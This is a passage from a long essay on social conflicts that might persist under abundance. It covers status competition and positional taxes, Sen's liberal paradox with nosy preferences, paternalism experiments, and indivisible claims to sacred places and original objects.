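Frank proposes taxing spending on status. Suppose four families spend 100, 200, 300 and 400 on weddings to outdo each other. If a tax leads each to spend half as much, the order of the weddings stays the same and the families have 500 left between them for other things. No family would want to cut back alone, because it would fall behind. Alpizar and colleagues show that it can be efficient to tax goods more heavily the more their value depends on how they compare with what others have.

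Such a tax needs good information about which spending is positional. The blog post *Mea Culpa* criticises Frank's book *Luxury Fever* for not providing this information, then lists four studies that do. In a Swedish survey, for example, people cared much more about relative standing in cars than in car safety, which would support taxing cars but exempting their safety features. But Solnick and Hemenway's survey found that attractiveness and intelligence, which a government can hardly tax, were among the most positional goods.

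The tax may also leave some people worse off. *Cardinal Sins?*, a theoretical paper on conspicuous consumption, considers people who care about the size of the gap between themselves and others as well as their rank. Maximizing total welfare can then leave the rich worse off, much as a rule against polluting a river can hurt a factory. The Pareto principle does not support such a change, since the rich would not agree to it.

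Under extreme material abundance, the tax would mostly save resources that weren't scarce. It could still help if people competed by spending time. For instance, a limit on working hours might give Ada and Bo their evenings back, but one of them would still rank below the other.

Another approach is to let people compete for status but favour contests with useful by-products. The economist Roger Congleton argued for this in *Efficient status seeking* (1989). According to *Some status games are worth playing*, an essay on that paper, two climbers racing to the highest peaks do little for anyone else, but scientists who compete for prestige produce knowledge that others can use. Congleton thought societies tend to move towards the more useful contests over time. Outsiders have reason to suppress contests that hurt them, such as duelling and street racing, and competitors often want something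 besides status, as when rich people show off at a charity ball.

This tendency is weaker when a whole society ranks people on one scale, such as wealth, ancestry or religious zeal. Few outsiders are left to object, and people who privately dislike the contest keep competing because they would lose too much by dropping out. A greater desire for status also doesn't necessarily lead people to do more useful work. *The Importance of Social Status in a Rent-Seeking Society* (2024) models people who can gain status by producing wealth or by fighting over what others have. In the model, their choice depends partly on the number of contestants and the security of property.

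Ada and Bo's contest is already a good one by Congleton's standard, because everyone else gets to hear the music. People would welcome new music just as much under abundance. But the listeners' pleasure doesn't help the composer who comes second, and prizes that encourage more people to compose would increase the number who don't come first.

### Ties and lotteries

Organisers can also make a ranking coarser, which Xiao calls pooling. A school can mark work as pass or fail, an airline can board everyone in one group, and an oversubscribed school can give every applicant the same chance through a lottery. With total pooling, everyone has a status of 0.5 and nobody gains by competing for more.

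Whether pooling helps the participants depends on how much their concern for status varies and on what they give up to get it. Suppose people compete through effort, which is lost, and the value they place on a full unit of status varies evenly between 0 and 1, measured in effort. Pooling gives them an average benefit of 0.25 without any effort. An open contest puts those who care most at the top, which raises the average benefit to about 0.33. But the contestants put in an average of about 0.17 in effort, leaving them with only about 0.17.

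Xiao proves a more general result using the failure rate. The failure rate at each level of concern for status is the density of people at that level divided by the share who care more. If the rate rises with the level, people with very strong concern are rare, and total pooling is best for participants on average. If it falls, a few people care very strongly, and strict ranking is best. For example, if the share of people who value status at more than *v* is 1/(1 + *v*)², an open contest gives participants an average benefit of about 0.67, compared with 0.5 under pooling. Most people would be better off with a tie, but the few who care most gain enough from the contest to outweigh the others' losses.

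Ranking is also better than pooling if people compete with money that the organiser can hand back. In the even case, participants keep the whole 0.33, because nothing is wasted and those ranked lower are compensated. This would probably not work under extreme abundance, where people have little use for money. Competing would still use up effort and time, so the results for lost effort are the better guide. In those results, pooling is better unless people differ greatly in how much they care about status.

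Those who run a contest may not want what is best for the contestants. Xiao shows that a seller can often earn more by offering more levels of status, under conditions where this makes buyers worse off. Sellers may also gain by making the lowest level worse, for instance by keeping customers without a priority ticket waiting longer than necessary. Excluding people raises the rank of some who remain, but in Xiao's results on lost effort it never helps people on average.

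Pooling works best where someone controls the ranking. A jury could declare Ada and Bo joint winners of every prize, but it could not make audiences admire them equally. A lottery could not secure admiration either, because people would know that the winner had only been lucky. Even a perfect tie would disappoint both composers, because each wants to be ahead.

### Many separate hierarchies

Each status hierarchy has only one top position, so creating more hierarchies seems a natural way to reduce conflict over rank. *Class, Flatus, Parties* (Farrell 2006) reports the writer Will Wilkinson's claim that people can avoid conflicts over position in a world where the dimensions of status keep multiplying. A Cato Institute essay in the same debate gives the example of a quarterback on a champion high-school team in a football-mad Texas town. A professional star like Peyton Manning is far better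 and more famous, but the quarterback never meets him and feels that he is at the top in his own town.

Suppose four people enter four contests and each comes first in a different one. By the status formula, the mean within each contest is still 0.5. But if each person cares only about the contest they win, all four have a status of 0.875 where it matters to them. No single hierarchy could give all four such a high status, and separate contests can do so only because the four disagree about which contest is important.

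There is some reason to think that hierarchies do multiply. In *Polycentric status contests* (2026), the economist Vlad Tarko models how suppliers respond when the price of a positional good changes. His model predicts that markets tend to break up the worst status contests into competing hierarchies, while governments often support a single one. Education is a partial example. A study by Di Stasio, Bol and Van de Werfhorst, cited by Xiao, found that education is less positional in countries with well-developed vocational training, where a future electrician is not simply ranked below a future lawyer. Education was still positional in those countries, though, and another study that Xiao cites found this in Germany.

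Tarko's prediction may not carry over fully to extreme abundance, since suppliers with everything they need would have little reason to respond to prices. But people who kept losing one contest would have plenty of time to start another. A harder problem is that people also rank the contests themselves. If everyone thinks opera matters more than song, the best songwriter may still feel second to the best opera composer. Admiration also takes other people's attention, so a person alone in a niche would have no audience there.

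Whether niches would satisfy Ada and Bo depends on what each means by first place. If Ada would be content as the most admired composer of operas and Bo as the most admired composer of string quartets, both can have what they want, and their conflict was never residual. A mediator should find out, because people often describe an ambition more broadly than they mean it. But as the case is described, each wants to be the most admired composer of all, and being first in opera would not give Ada that if more people admire Bo.

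Keeping Ada and Bo apart would not help either. If they lived in separate communities and never heard of each other, each might feel like the most admired composer alive, but one of them would be wrong. The feeling would be enough for some people, but Ada and Bo want it to be true. It is hard to say how many people are like them, because the income questions in these surveys compared respondents with people in general and did not cover whether they would settle for ranking high in a smaller group.

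## Preferences about how other people live

Cy's objection to Ada changing her body is a nosy preference and is unrelated to rank. Other nosy preferences concern what strangers eat, whom they marry or which gods they worship.

Voting is a poor way to handle such preferences. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) starts from the common complaint that majority rule lets most of a community decide things that are none of its business. In Sen's examples, you should be free to have pink walls even if most people would prefer white, and to sleep on your back or your belly even if the majority is "nosey enough" to care. Sen asked whether another procedure could protect such choices, and proved that even minimal protection can conflict with the Pareto principle.

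### Sen's theorem

The theorem is about procedures that combine each person's ranking of the possible states of society into one social ranking. A state is a complete description of society, down to the colour of everyone's walls. Sen required less of the social ranking than Arrow had. It only has to give every finite set of options at least one best member, meaning one that no other option in the set ranks above. Sen then set three conditions.

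- **Unrestricted preferences.** The procedure must work whatever rankings people have.
- **The Pareto principle.** If everyone prefers one option to another, society ranks it higher.
- **Minimal liberalism.** At least two people are each decisive over at least one pair of options. Someone is decisive over a pair if society must rank the two options as that person does, whatever everyone else thinks.

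The third condition is very weak. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, a set of lecture slides on Sen's paper, Geist (2009) points out that a single pair of complete states does not even cover a full right to choose how to sleep. That right would require a pair for every way the rest of the world might be. Even so, no procedure can meet all three conditions.

Sen's example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude finds the book indecent and wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would get more enjoyment from the thought of Prude having to read it.

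| | Prude | Lewd |
|---|---|---|
| Best | No one reads | Prude reads |
| Middle | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
| Worst | Lewd reads | No one reads |

The proof takes three steps.

1. Prude decides whether Prude reads. Prude prefers "no one reads" to "Prude reads", so society must rank "no one reads" above "Prude reads".
2. Lewd decides whether Lewd reads. Lewd prefers "Lewd reads" to "no one reads", so society must rank "Lewd reads" above "no one reads".
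3. Both prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so by the Pareto principle society must rank "Prude reads" above "Lewd reads".

"Prude reads" now ranks above "Lewd reads", which ranks above "no one reads", which ranks above "Prude reads". Every option ranks below another, so none is best.

In this example the two protected pairs share an option, "no one reads". The general proof has to cover two other cases. If both people are decisive over the same pair, a contradiction arises whenever they disagree about it. In the other case, the two pairs, *x*, *y* and *z*, *w*, have no option in common. Suppose the first person ranks the four options *w*, *x*, *y*, *z* from best to worst, and the second ranks them *y*, *z*, *w*, *x*. The first person's right puts *x* above *y*, and the second's puts *z* above *w*. Both people prefer *w* to *x* and *y* to *z*. This again produces a cycle, from *w* to *x*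 to *y* to *z* and back to *w*.

Geist shows that letting society choose an option without ranking them all helps only if the conditions still apply to pairs. Suppose instead that society may never choose an option if everyone prefers another available one, or if the person with the right to decide between it and an alternative prefers the alternative. Prude's right then rules out "Prude reads", Lewd's right rules out "no one reads", and the Pareto principle rules out "Lewd reads", so no option is left.

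The proof does not depend on any assumption about resources, so it still holds under abundance. In the example, a second copy of the book would add the option that both read it. Suppose Prude ranks this option last, because Prude would have to read the book without keeping it from Lewd. Prude's right to decide what Prude reads then puts "Lewd reads" above "both read". The other three options still form a cycle, so none of the four is best.

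### Two houses and a prayer

The philosopher Allan Gibbard gave an example in which nobody needs to share anything. Alice and Bob are neighbours who detest each other. Alice loves blue and hates red, while Bob loves green and hates yellow. Each would put up with the colour they hate on their own house if the other had to do the same.

| Alice's house | Bob's house | Alice's ranking | Bob's ranking |
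|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | Yellow | 1st | 4th |
| Red | Yellow | 2nd | 2nd |
| Blue | Green | 3rd | 3rd |
| Red | Green | 4th | 1st |

Alice prefers her own house blue and Bob prefers his green, whatever colour the other chooses. Even with free paint in every colour, if each decides alone, her house will be blue and his green, although both would prefer hers red and his yellow.

The dispute between Ada and Cy does not have this structure. Letting Ada decide disappoints Cy, but no other outcome is better for both of them, so it does not violate the Pareto principle. Sen's theorem needs more than one nosy person. To turn the dispute into one of Sen's cases, suppose Cy prays every morning to a god whom Ada thinks it degrading to worship, and Ada minds this as much as Cy minds the change to her body. Each gains 1 by doing as they like and loses 2 if the other does. If both go ahead, each ends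 up at 1 − 2 = −1, which is worse for both than the 0 they would get if neither did. Yet each gains 1 by going ahead, whatever the other does.

If each person lost only 0.5 from the other's choice, both would end up at 0.5 when they did as they liked, and the conflict with the Pareto principle would disappear. The conflict arises here only if each person cares more about the other's private business than about their own. The rankings alone show that this is also true of Prude and Lewd. Prude would read a hated book to keep Lewd from reading it, and Lewd would give up an enjoyable one to have Prude read it.

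The economist Julian Blau proved in 1975 that Sen's paradox can arise only when people have nosy preferences. In the simple case where each person cares only about their own private matter, and each protected pair differs only in the private matter of the person who decides it, following someone's right benefits that person and harms nobody. Following a unanimous preference benefits everyone. Each step in the social ranking therefore makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off, so a series of steps can never lead back to where it began. For the same reason, the paradox does not arise in Hume's land of plenty.

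Much everyday liberal thinking assumes that everyone will be better off if people mind their own business and take on only the obligations they choose. In a comment on *Lewd and Prude* (Holbo 2009), a blog post about Sen's example, Jacob T. Levy calls the theorem a useful reminder that this assumption depends on people caring mainly about their own affairs, and that the harmony breaks down once some of them are sadists or care about status. Levy doubts that the formal proof adds much, but without it one might hope that a cleverer procedure could restore the harmony.

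Individual rights can still conflict with the Pareto principle when people understand the same events differently, for instance if Prude sees corruption in a book that Lewd sees as only a novel. The philosopher Hun Chung proved this by extending the theorem to such cases, according to the science blog Mapping Ignorance. The result counts against another hope, that the paradox depended on assuming that everyone describes the options in the same way.

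### Whether an objection makes the matter public

Some critics deny that the protected choices are private. Hillinger and Lapham argued in 1971 that there is no general presumption in favour of freedom when one person's choice affects the welfare of others. On this view, if Ada's new body makes Cy miserable, her choice is not only her own concern.

Sen (1971) replied that if liberalism protects an action only when nobody objects to it, it never requires anything that the Pareto principle does not already require. This version of liberalism, which Sen called an "empty box", would not help protect privacy or minority rights, which matter precisely when other people do object.

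The reply is convincing but incomplete. People need protection for their reading or their clothes only when somebody wants to stop them, but Hillinger and Lapham are right that some effects on others matter. If Ada's new body gave off poisonous fumes, Cy would have a different kind of complaint. A defender of private choice has to distinguish fumes from misery, and a ranking of outcomes doesn't show the difference, because Cy might put both at the bottom.

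*The Impossibility of a Paretian (Il)liberal* (2023), a historical review of these debates, concludes that Sen's critics in 1971 and 1996 both judged his liberalism to be rather "illiberal". The criticism has some merit, because Sen's framework has society rank whole states of the world, including who reads what, and then requires it to rank some of them as a particular person does. Many liberals would say that society should not rank Lewd's reading at all. The theories that treat rights as contracts or as moves in a game start from this objection.

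### Trading rights away

Prude and Lewd would willingly sign a contract under which Prude reads the book and Lewd doesn't, because they both prefer that outcome to "Lewd reads". Robert Nozick and Gibbard objected that Sen's rights leave no room for such bargains.

Gibbard defined rights so that, roughly, a person's right lapses if insisting on it would lead, through other people's rights and unanimous preferences, to an outcome they like less than the one they rejected. If Prude insists on "no one reads" over "Prude reads", Lewd's right leads to "Lewd reads", which Prude likes least. Prude does better to waive the right, so the outcome is "Prude reads". Karni's *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics* (1976) confirms that Gibbard's version of rights is consistent with the Pareto principle and with unrestricted preferences.

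Holbo thinks this dissolves the paradox. People who are free to choose and make contracts will sometimes make silly ones, and that is compatible with liberalism. But the right no longer secures what it seemed to secure. The person who hates the book ends up reading it and the person who would enjoy it goes without, each because of an opinion about the other's reading.

Someone also has to enforce the bargain. A commenter on Holbo's post points out that if Lewd picks up the book a week later, the state would have to penalise Lewd for reading in private. The commenter argues that a liberal state should refuse to enforce some contracts, even freely made ones. Another commenter replies that Prude and Lewd need only an informal agreement between friends. That would be enough for people who keep their word for its own sake, but Alice and Bob, who hate each other, would each have a reason to repaint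 as soon as the other had finished.

Abundance makes the informal version harder because that version relies on a shortage of copies. With one copy, Prude and Lewd need no contract if Prude chooses first. Prude can see that Lewd will read the book if Prude refuses it, so Prude reads it. With unlimited copies, Lewd can read the book even if Prude does too. Prude would foresee this and leave the book alone, since reading it would gain nothing.

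Someone can also have a preference without being willing to trade on it. Prude might be unhappy that Lewd reads the book and still think it wrong to bargain over someone else's reading. In *Rights*, a rejoinder to a symposium on the paradox, Sen (1996) suggests that reflecting on the paradox can change how we interpret "preference" and "unanimity". Prude and Lewd are unanimous that Prude should be the one to read the book if a preference includes everything a person would like to be true, but they may not be if it includes only what a person would be willing to press for.

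Contracts do not help resolve the original dispute between Ada and Cy. Both would have to accept the terms, and Ada would want something in return for keeping her human form. Cy would have to offer something that abundance does not already supply.

### Rights as permitted moves

When people talk about a right to choose their clothes, they usually mean that they may wear whatever they like, not that society must rank outcomes in a certain order. Suzumura traces this idea from a few pages by Nozick in 1974 to the game-theoretic accounts of Peter Gärdenfors (1981) and Robert Sugden (1985). Nozick suggested that people exercise their rights first, which settles some features of the world, and that any social ranking then applies only to what remains open. In the later accounts, a right is a set of moves that a person may make in a game, and everyone's moves together determine the outcome.

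In *Individual Rights Revisited* (1992), Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura use a counterexample to argue that Sen's formulation often conflicts with our intuitive idea of a right. In Geist's version, two people, here called Mira and Noor, each choose a white or a blue shirt without knowing what the other will wear. Mira prefers that their shirts match, and Noor prefers that they differ.

| Mira's shirt | Noor's shirt | Mira's ranking | Noor's ranking |
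|---|---|---|---|
| White | White | 1st | 3rd |
| Blue | Blue | 2nd | 4th |
| Blue | White | 3rd | 1st |
| White | Blue | 4th | 2nd |

Suppose Mira and Noor each cautiously choose the shirt whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Mira wears blue because its worst outcome is her third choice, while the worst outcome of wearing white is her fourth. By the same reasoning, Noor wears white. Mira would have preferred that they both wear white, and that outcome differs from the actual one only in her own shirt. If she has a right over that pair of outcomes in Sen's sense, society has violated it. Yet Mira chose the blue shirt herself, and nobody interfered.

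The same table shows another problem for Sen's formulation. Suppose each person is decisive over every pair of outcomes that differs only in their own shirt. Mira's right puts white–white above blue–white, Noor's puts blue–white above blue–blue, Mira's puts blue–blue above white–blue, and Noor's puts white–blue above white–white. The rights form a cycle even without the Pareto principle, which is a strong reason to prefer the permitted-moves account of a right over one's shirt.

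It does not remove the conflict with the Pareto principle. If Alice and Bob each paint their own house as they please, both act within their rights, but they end up with blue and green when both still prefer red and yellow. In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) makes the general point that attending only to the process of choice does not resolve the paradox. He distinguishes the process aspect of liberty, which is being in charge of one's own choices whatever comes of them, from the opportunity aspect, which is being able to achieve what one would choose in one's private life. Sen accepts that the original formulation was incomplete because it covered only opportunity, but argues that an account covering only process would be just as narrow.

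Suppose the law permits Ada to change her body, but she needs a surgeon, and every surgeon shares Cy's view and declines. The surgeons have all acted within their rights. On the narrower account, in which liberty consists only of permissions, Ada lacks no liberty. That is defensible, since the surgeons' refusals deserve respect too, but it misses the fact that she still can't make the change the law permits.

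### Limiting the Pareto principle

Sen himself concluded in 1970 that the Pareto principle, which many economists had treated as almost beyond dispute, can have deeply illiberal consequences, and that people with liberal values may sometimes have to reject it. In the example, society would then rank "Lewd reads" above "no one reads" and "no one reads" above "Prude reads", even though both people prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads".

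This means accepting an outcome that everybody likes less than another available one. Defenders of the principle think it is absurd for a society to choose such an outcome. The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell drew the opposite lesson from a more general version of the conflict. They argued that anyone who gives independent weight to fairness must sometimes favour rules that make everyone worse off, and they saw this as a serious challenge to ideas of fairness.

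That challenge is weaker for nosy preferences than for others. If everyone in a village wants a working well, the case for the well is that each villager will be able to drink. Prude and Lewd, by contrast, agree about the book for opposite reasons. Prude wants to protect Lewd from it, and Lewd wants to inflict it on Prude. It seems reasonable to give less weight to that kind of agreement.

Giving nosy preferences less weight means looking at people's reasons. Geist explains that this is awkward because the procedures in Sen's theorem use only rankings, so one that discounts preferences based on the reasons behind them is a different kind of procedure. The evidence about reasons is also indirect. Prude may be worried about how Lewd will behave after reading the book, which is a concern about consequences rather than mere nosiness. Excluding nosy preferences altogether would face the same difficulty.

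By 1999 Sen had come to see liberty and unanimity as principles that each have a claim and limit each other, rather than as a choice of one over the other. To decide which should give way, society would have to consider people's political values as well as their desires, including what priority they think their own desires should have. If Prude says, "I would rather read it than let Lewd read it, but that is not for society to act on," the unanimous preference gives way to liberty without overriding anyone's considered view.

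This is the most attractive of Sen's suggestions, and it would probably settle many cases, because most people who dislike a neighbour's habits do not want the law to forbid them. It would not settle Cy's case, because Cy may hold, as a considered political view, that a society should not permit changes beyond the human form, while Ada holds that it should. Asking about their political values turns a disagreement about Ada's body into one about priorities, and abundance affects neither.

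Another approach is to apply the Pareto principle only once, when people choose a code of rights, and then let them act freely within the code. *Constitutional and Liberal Rights* (Mueller 1996) examines rights that come from a constitution every member of a community has agreed to. Such rights can produce a similar paradox, but if the constitution protects well-chosen actions, the paradox will be unlikely and the losses small. People would then have a good reason to keep the rights even when breaking them would suit everyone.

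The argument depends on everyone agreeing to the constitution. Someone with ordinary nosy preferences might accept a rule that protects all private choices, because they value the protection more than the power to interfere. Cy would accept it only if Cy's own freedom mattered more to Cy than permanently stopping every change of this kind everywhere. Sen suggested in 1970 that the ultimate guarantee of liberty may be people who have learned to respect each other's personal choices, rather than any rule for combining preferences. He may well be right, but this amounts to hoping that the preferences that cause the conflict will become rare.

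### Adding up how much people mind

Sen's theorem uses only the order in which people rank the options. If we could also measure how much each person cares, on a common scale, we could choose the outcome with the highest total. Few people care much whether a stranger sleeps on their back or their belly. The sleeper's own comfort would easily outweigh any objections, so society would leave the sleeper alone without needing a rule about rights.

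This method is weak when many people can object. Suppose the change to Ada's body is worth 1 to her, and each of *n* other people minds it by an amount *c*. The total favours Ada as long as *nc* is less than 1. If eight billion people object, a feeling one eight-billionth as strong as Ada's is enough to stop her, though each of them might barely notice it. Sen's theorem does not apply to this case, because Ada's disagreement means there is no unanimous preference, but she still loses the decision under this method.

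The method also requires the common scale that Arrow thought meaningless. Sen argued in his Nobel lecture that even with such a scale, the comparison would be irrelevant. Ada has a claim to decide about her own body because it is hers, not because she wants the change more than Cy wants to prevent it. The Pareto principle doesn't depend on comparing strengths either, since it only requires that everyone prefer the same option. Sen contrasts this with Arrow's impossibility result, which comparisons between people can help to overcome.

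Someone who thinks that only total wellbeing matters will reject Sen's view, because they value a private sphere only if it makes people better off overall. They can still argue for letting people live as they like, since people usually know best what suits them and constant interference would make everybody miserable. In a world with few nosy people, their advice would mostly match Sen's. The two views lead to different advice when many people dislike what a few do, and in that case a right would protect the few better.

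Abundance may make that situation more common. In a poor society, someone might want a forbidden medicine because it is the only cure they can get. Under abundance they could get another cure, and the dispute would end. The remaining conflicts would involve people who want the very thing that others object to.

### How real these preferences are

The theorem requires a procedure to work for all possible rankings, so a sceptic might accept the proof and still doubt that real people have preferences like Prude's and Lewd's. Good evidence shows that many people will restrict a stranger's choices, but much of it concerns people who are trying to help.

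In an experiment reported in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020) had some participants decide which options others could choose from. Each option combined a payment that day with another half a year later, and a larger immediate payment meant a smaller total. In one set, the options paid 0 that day and 15 later, 2 and then 9, or 4 and then 2. The participants making the decisions had to either include or exclude each option, with no default. About 15% withheld the middle option and 31% withheld the most impatient one.

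The design of Ambuehl and colleagues' experiment rules out two innocent explanations for removing someone else's options. In earlier experiments, participants could not give advice, so removing an option may have been their only way to express an opinion. In one by Krawczyk and Wozny, for example, people could remove a healthy or an unhealthy lunch from someone else's menu. Ambuehl and colleagues let participants send any message they liked and mark an option with a warning, but many still removed options. Participants also could not have been sparing the other person a struggle with temptation, because that person ranked all three options without knowing which were available and then received the highest-ranked available option.

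The restrictors mostly believed they were helping the other person, and those who imposed the tightest limits believed it most strongly. The researchers found no sign that people intervened because they enjoyed control or wanted something to do. Participants imposed much more patience on someone they knew was unhappy about being impatient than on someone who was content with it.

Other results make the restrictions look more like attachment to a way of living than like concern for another person's welfare, which better information might satisfy. The restrictors became slightly stricter once all the payments were in the future, when they should have relaxed if they had been worried about the pull of immediate money. Patient people imposed more patience than impatient people did, as if they wanted others to live up to their own ideals. They also tended to assume, wrongly, that others would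 choose much as they would. Even people who gave weight to the other person's preferences would not tolerate choices beyond a certain level of impatience.

Participants who imposed more restrictions in the laboratory also gave more support to real policies in a neighbouring country, where the rules would not affect them. These policies were taxes on harmful goods and limits on high-interest loans. Lighter drinkers were more supportive of higher alcohol taxes there.

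The experiment shows how many people will interfere when withholding an option is as easy as allowing it, but not how much they would give up to interfere. Even when interfering was this easy, more than two-thirds left the most impatient option available. Under abundance, nobody would have a reason to stop a stranger from taking 4 now instead of 15 later, since the stranger could have any sum at any time. But the restrictors' readiness to treat their own ideals as good for everyone might persist.

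Opposition to voluntary trades raises the same question about motives. The economist Alvin Roth studies "repugnant" transactions, which some people want to make and others want to prevent even though they aren't involved. People who oppose paid surrogacy often want to protect the women who might become surrogates. Opposition to same-sex marriage is harder to explain as protection, because the couple aren't asking for it and the objectors seldom claim to be acting for them. Kidney donation falls between these cases. Ambuehl and colleagues note that people may call it unethical to pay a donor and yet approve when two patients' donors exchange kidneys. They suggest that this difference, too, may come from people judging others by their own preferences.

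Abundance would ease some of these disputes more than others. If patients could have a manufactured kidney on request, nobody would need to buy one and no poor person would feel pressed to sell. Much of the argument over surrogacy might also end if there were a safe alternative to pregnancy and no woman needed the money. But same-sex couples would still want to marry however rich everyone became, and people who objected to the marriages themselves would still object. Evidence about marriage, worship and sexual conduct is therefore a better guide to the conflicts that would remain than evidence about organ sales.

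Surveys ask about such conduct, including those Strimling and colleagues used to track opinion on homosexuality. But disapproval is weaker than a nosy preference like Cy's. Someone who tells an interviewer that a practice is never justifiable may want the law to forbid it, may want only to keep it out of their own family, or may not think about it again. To find people like Cy, a survey would have to ask respondents whether they would still object to a practice that harmed nobody, that everyone involved was happy with, and that they would never see.

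## Claims to something only one party can have

Bo and Cy can be in conflict over the island without objecting to anything about each other's lives. Each makes an exclusive claim, wanting to be the island's only holder.

Someone can make an exclusive claim without caring about rank. Bo might want the island just as much if nobody knew who held it, or if Cy had a finer island elsewhere. The claim need not involve a sacred value either, since the claimant may accept a trade. Bo might give up the island for something Bo wants more, but no payment would persuade Cy to let anyone disturb the burial ground. People often have mixed motives, as when a collector wants an original painting partly for itself and partly to outdo other collectors.

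These claims outlast abundance only if no substitute would satisfy the claimants and they are unwilling to share. Two people who each occasionally want to see a composer's manuscript can both visit it in a museum. Holy places are often harder to share. Perez (2024), in *The Different Options for Administering Israel’s Holiest Sites*, calls them "thick sites", places to which several groups attach incompatible meanings, each so important to its group that no other place will do.

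Exclusive claims on people differ from claims on things and places because people have wants of their own. If two suitors each want to be Dee's only spouse, no amount of wealth will produce a second Dee, but the choice is hers. Drawing lots for her or selling her to the higher bidder would treat her as property. The rejected suitor's want remains unmet, but no public procedure is needed once Dee has the choice. Such procedures are therefore mainly useful for settling exclusive claims to things and places.

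### Why a perfect copy may not do

Bo and Cy would both refuse an exact replica of the island. An experiment by Gjersoe, Newman and colleagues (2014), in *Individualism and the Extended-Self*, suggests that this attitude to copies is common. They asked 241 adults in the United States and India to imagine a machine that could duplicate any object perfectly. Each person rated one object and its copy. The ratings, from 0 to 100, combined the item's estimated price, how much the person would like to own it, and whether it belonged in a museum.

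| Object | US: original | US: copy | India: original | India: copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painting by a famous artist | 76 | 39 | 70 | 57 |
| President Kennedy's sweater | 79 | 29 | 60 | 49 |
| Dinosaur bone | 84 | 44 | 73 | 45 |
| Moon rock | 80 | 49 | 76 | 44 |

The Indian respondents' preference for the original sweater could have been due to chance. The researchers repeated the experiment with 609 people, this time using a sweater that had belonged to each respondent's favourite living celebrity. Indians now clearly valued the original more than the copy, but the gap was still larger among Americans. The two groups hardly differed over the bone and the rock, so Gjersoe and colleagues conclude that individualist cultures put more value on objects connected with a particular person.

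These ratings show that origins matter to people, but not how many would make an exclusive claim. Part of each rating was a price, which depends on what other buyers would pay, and resale value would mean little under abundance. Someone who thinks a painting belongs in a museum may also be happy for everyone to share it.

In five experiments, Newman and Bloom (2012), in *Art and authenticity*, found that people value an original artwork as the product of a unique creative act and for its physical contact with the artist. Both are facts about the object's past, so a better copying machine could not reproduce them. Hyperallergic's *Why Artworks Are Like People* describes a related study in which 37 undergraduates read about an artwork or a tool that was duplicated exactly before the original was destroyed. They were less inclined to see the duplicate as a continuation of the original for artworks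 than for tools, but more inclined to see a duplicate artwork that way if the original artist had made it.

Religions have long made copies of their sacred sites, but people still travel to the originals. *What Is Sacred Space?* (Hassner, 2021) explains that a synagogue recalls the design of the Temple in Jerusalem and a church recalls the Holy Sepulchre, though such buildings, which serve for ordinary worship, keep "but a faint echo of the original". Some Jews leave written prayers between the stones of the Western Wall because they believe God's presence is stronger there than elsewhere.

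People can also create exclusive claims where none existed. *Artificial Authenticity* (Adler, 2023) compares the art market with the market in non-fungible tokens, which are digital certificates often attached to images that anyone can copy for free. Buyers still paid vast sums for these tokens. Some hoped to resell at a profit or to show off, and those motives are not exclusive claims. But the example suggests that people still care which one is the original even when copies are free.

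### The debate on indivisible stakes

A stake is indivisible if the parties cannot split it into shares worth having. Political scientists have debated whether such stakes can explain wars. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts by asking why rational states fight, since war is costly and they should be able to find a settlement that both prefer. Suppose two states are disputing $100, and each could go to war at a cost of $20 for an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each, so both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30.

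If nobody can split the $100, one side gets everything and the other gets nothing. The side with nothing would do better to fight for an expected $30. Fearon accepts this as a logically sound explanation for war but doubts that it often applies, for three reasons.

- Most disputes between states involve several issues, which allows many possible settlements.
- States can make side payments, which are transfers that compensate a party for accepting an outcome it dislikes, or link the dispute to another one. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia.
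- The parties can take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts and avoid costly wars.

Fearon also argues that an issue often becomes indivisible because of politics rather than its own nature. The Franco-Prussian War arose from a dispute over which prince should have the Spanish throne. Two princes could in principle have ruled in alternate years, but this would have broken too many conventions to work in Spain. Similarly, rulers bought, sold and divided land more easily before the rise of nationalism.

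Abundance weakens the argument that side payments can resolve disputes over indivisible issues. Game Theory 101's *Issue Indivisibility* makes this argument, using control of an island as an example. France had uses for American money, but Cy already has everything money could buy. Bo would have to offer something that nobody can reproduce, such as giving up a claim to another place that Cy wants.

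Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, uses a lottery to show that two states disputing an indivisible territory always have an agreement that both prefer to war. Suppose state A would win a war with probability *p*, and fighting would destroy a fraction *d* of the territory's value. War is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to A and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to B. A lottery with the same odds is worth *p* to A and 1 − *p* to B, which is more for both. If *p* is 0.7 and *d* is 0.2, war is worth 0.56 to A and 0.24 to B, while the lottery is worth 0.7 and 0.3. The states fail to agree because neither can be sure the other will keep to the result. Powell compares this with a contract dispute. Both parties would rather go to arbitration than pay for a trial, but arbitration achieves little if the loser can ignore the decision.

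A lottery does not have to give both parties equal chances for both to prefer it to war. A coin toss would give A only 0.5, which is less than A expects from fighting, so a strong party may reject one even if it would keep its word.

Hassner stresses that giving half of a shrine to a rival religion may spoil the other half as well. Believers regard a holy place as a point where heaven and earth meet, and the wrong conduct there can desecrate it, so the community has to mark exact boundaries and control who enters and how they behave. *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible*, by Sosis, quotes an earlier work in which Hassner concluded that negotiation or compromise cannot resolve conflicts over sacred space. But compromise can reduce the violence, and *War on Sacred Grounds* (Hassner, 2025) examines settlements that did so in Jerusalem in 1967 and in Mecca in 1979.

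Sosis agrees that shrines and sacred objects are generally indivisible but argues that sacred land is not. A shrine has definite edges, but people's idea of a holy land is abstract and may not match any map, so they can give up some of the ground and keep the idea whole. Israeli governments from 1972 onwards declared Gaza eternally united with Israel, yet Israel handed governance of Gaza to the Palestine Liberation Organization in 1993 and dismantled its settlements there in 2005. This is good evidence that official declarations can overstate a claim, though it doesn't show that the settlers who had to leave were willing to give up the land.

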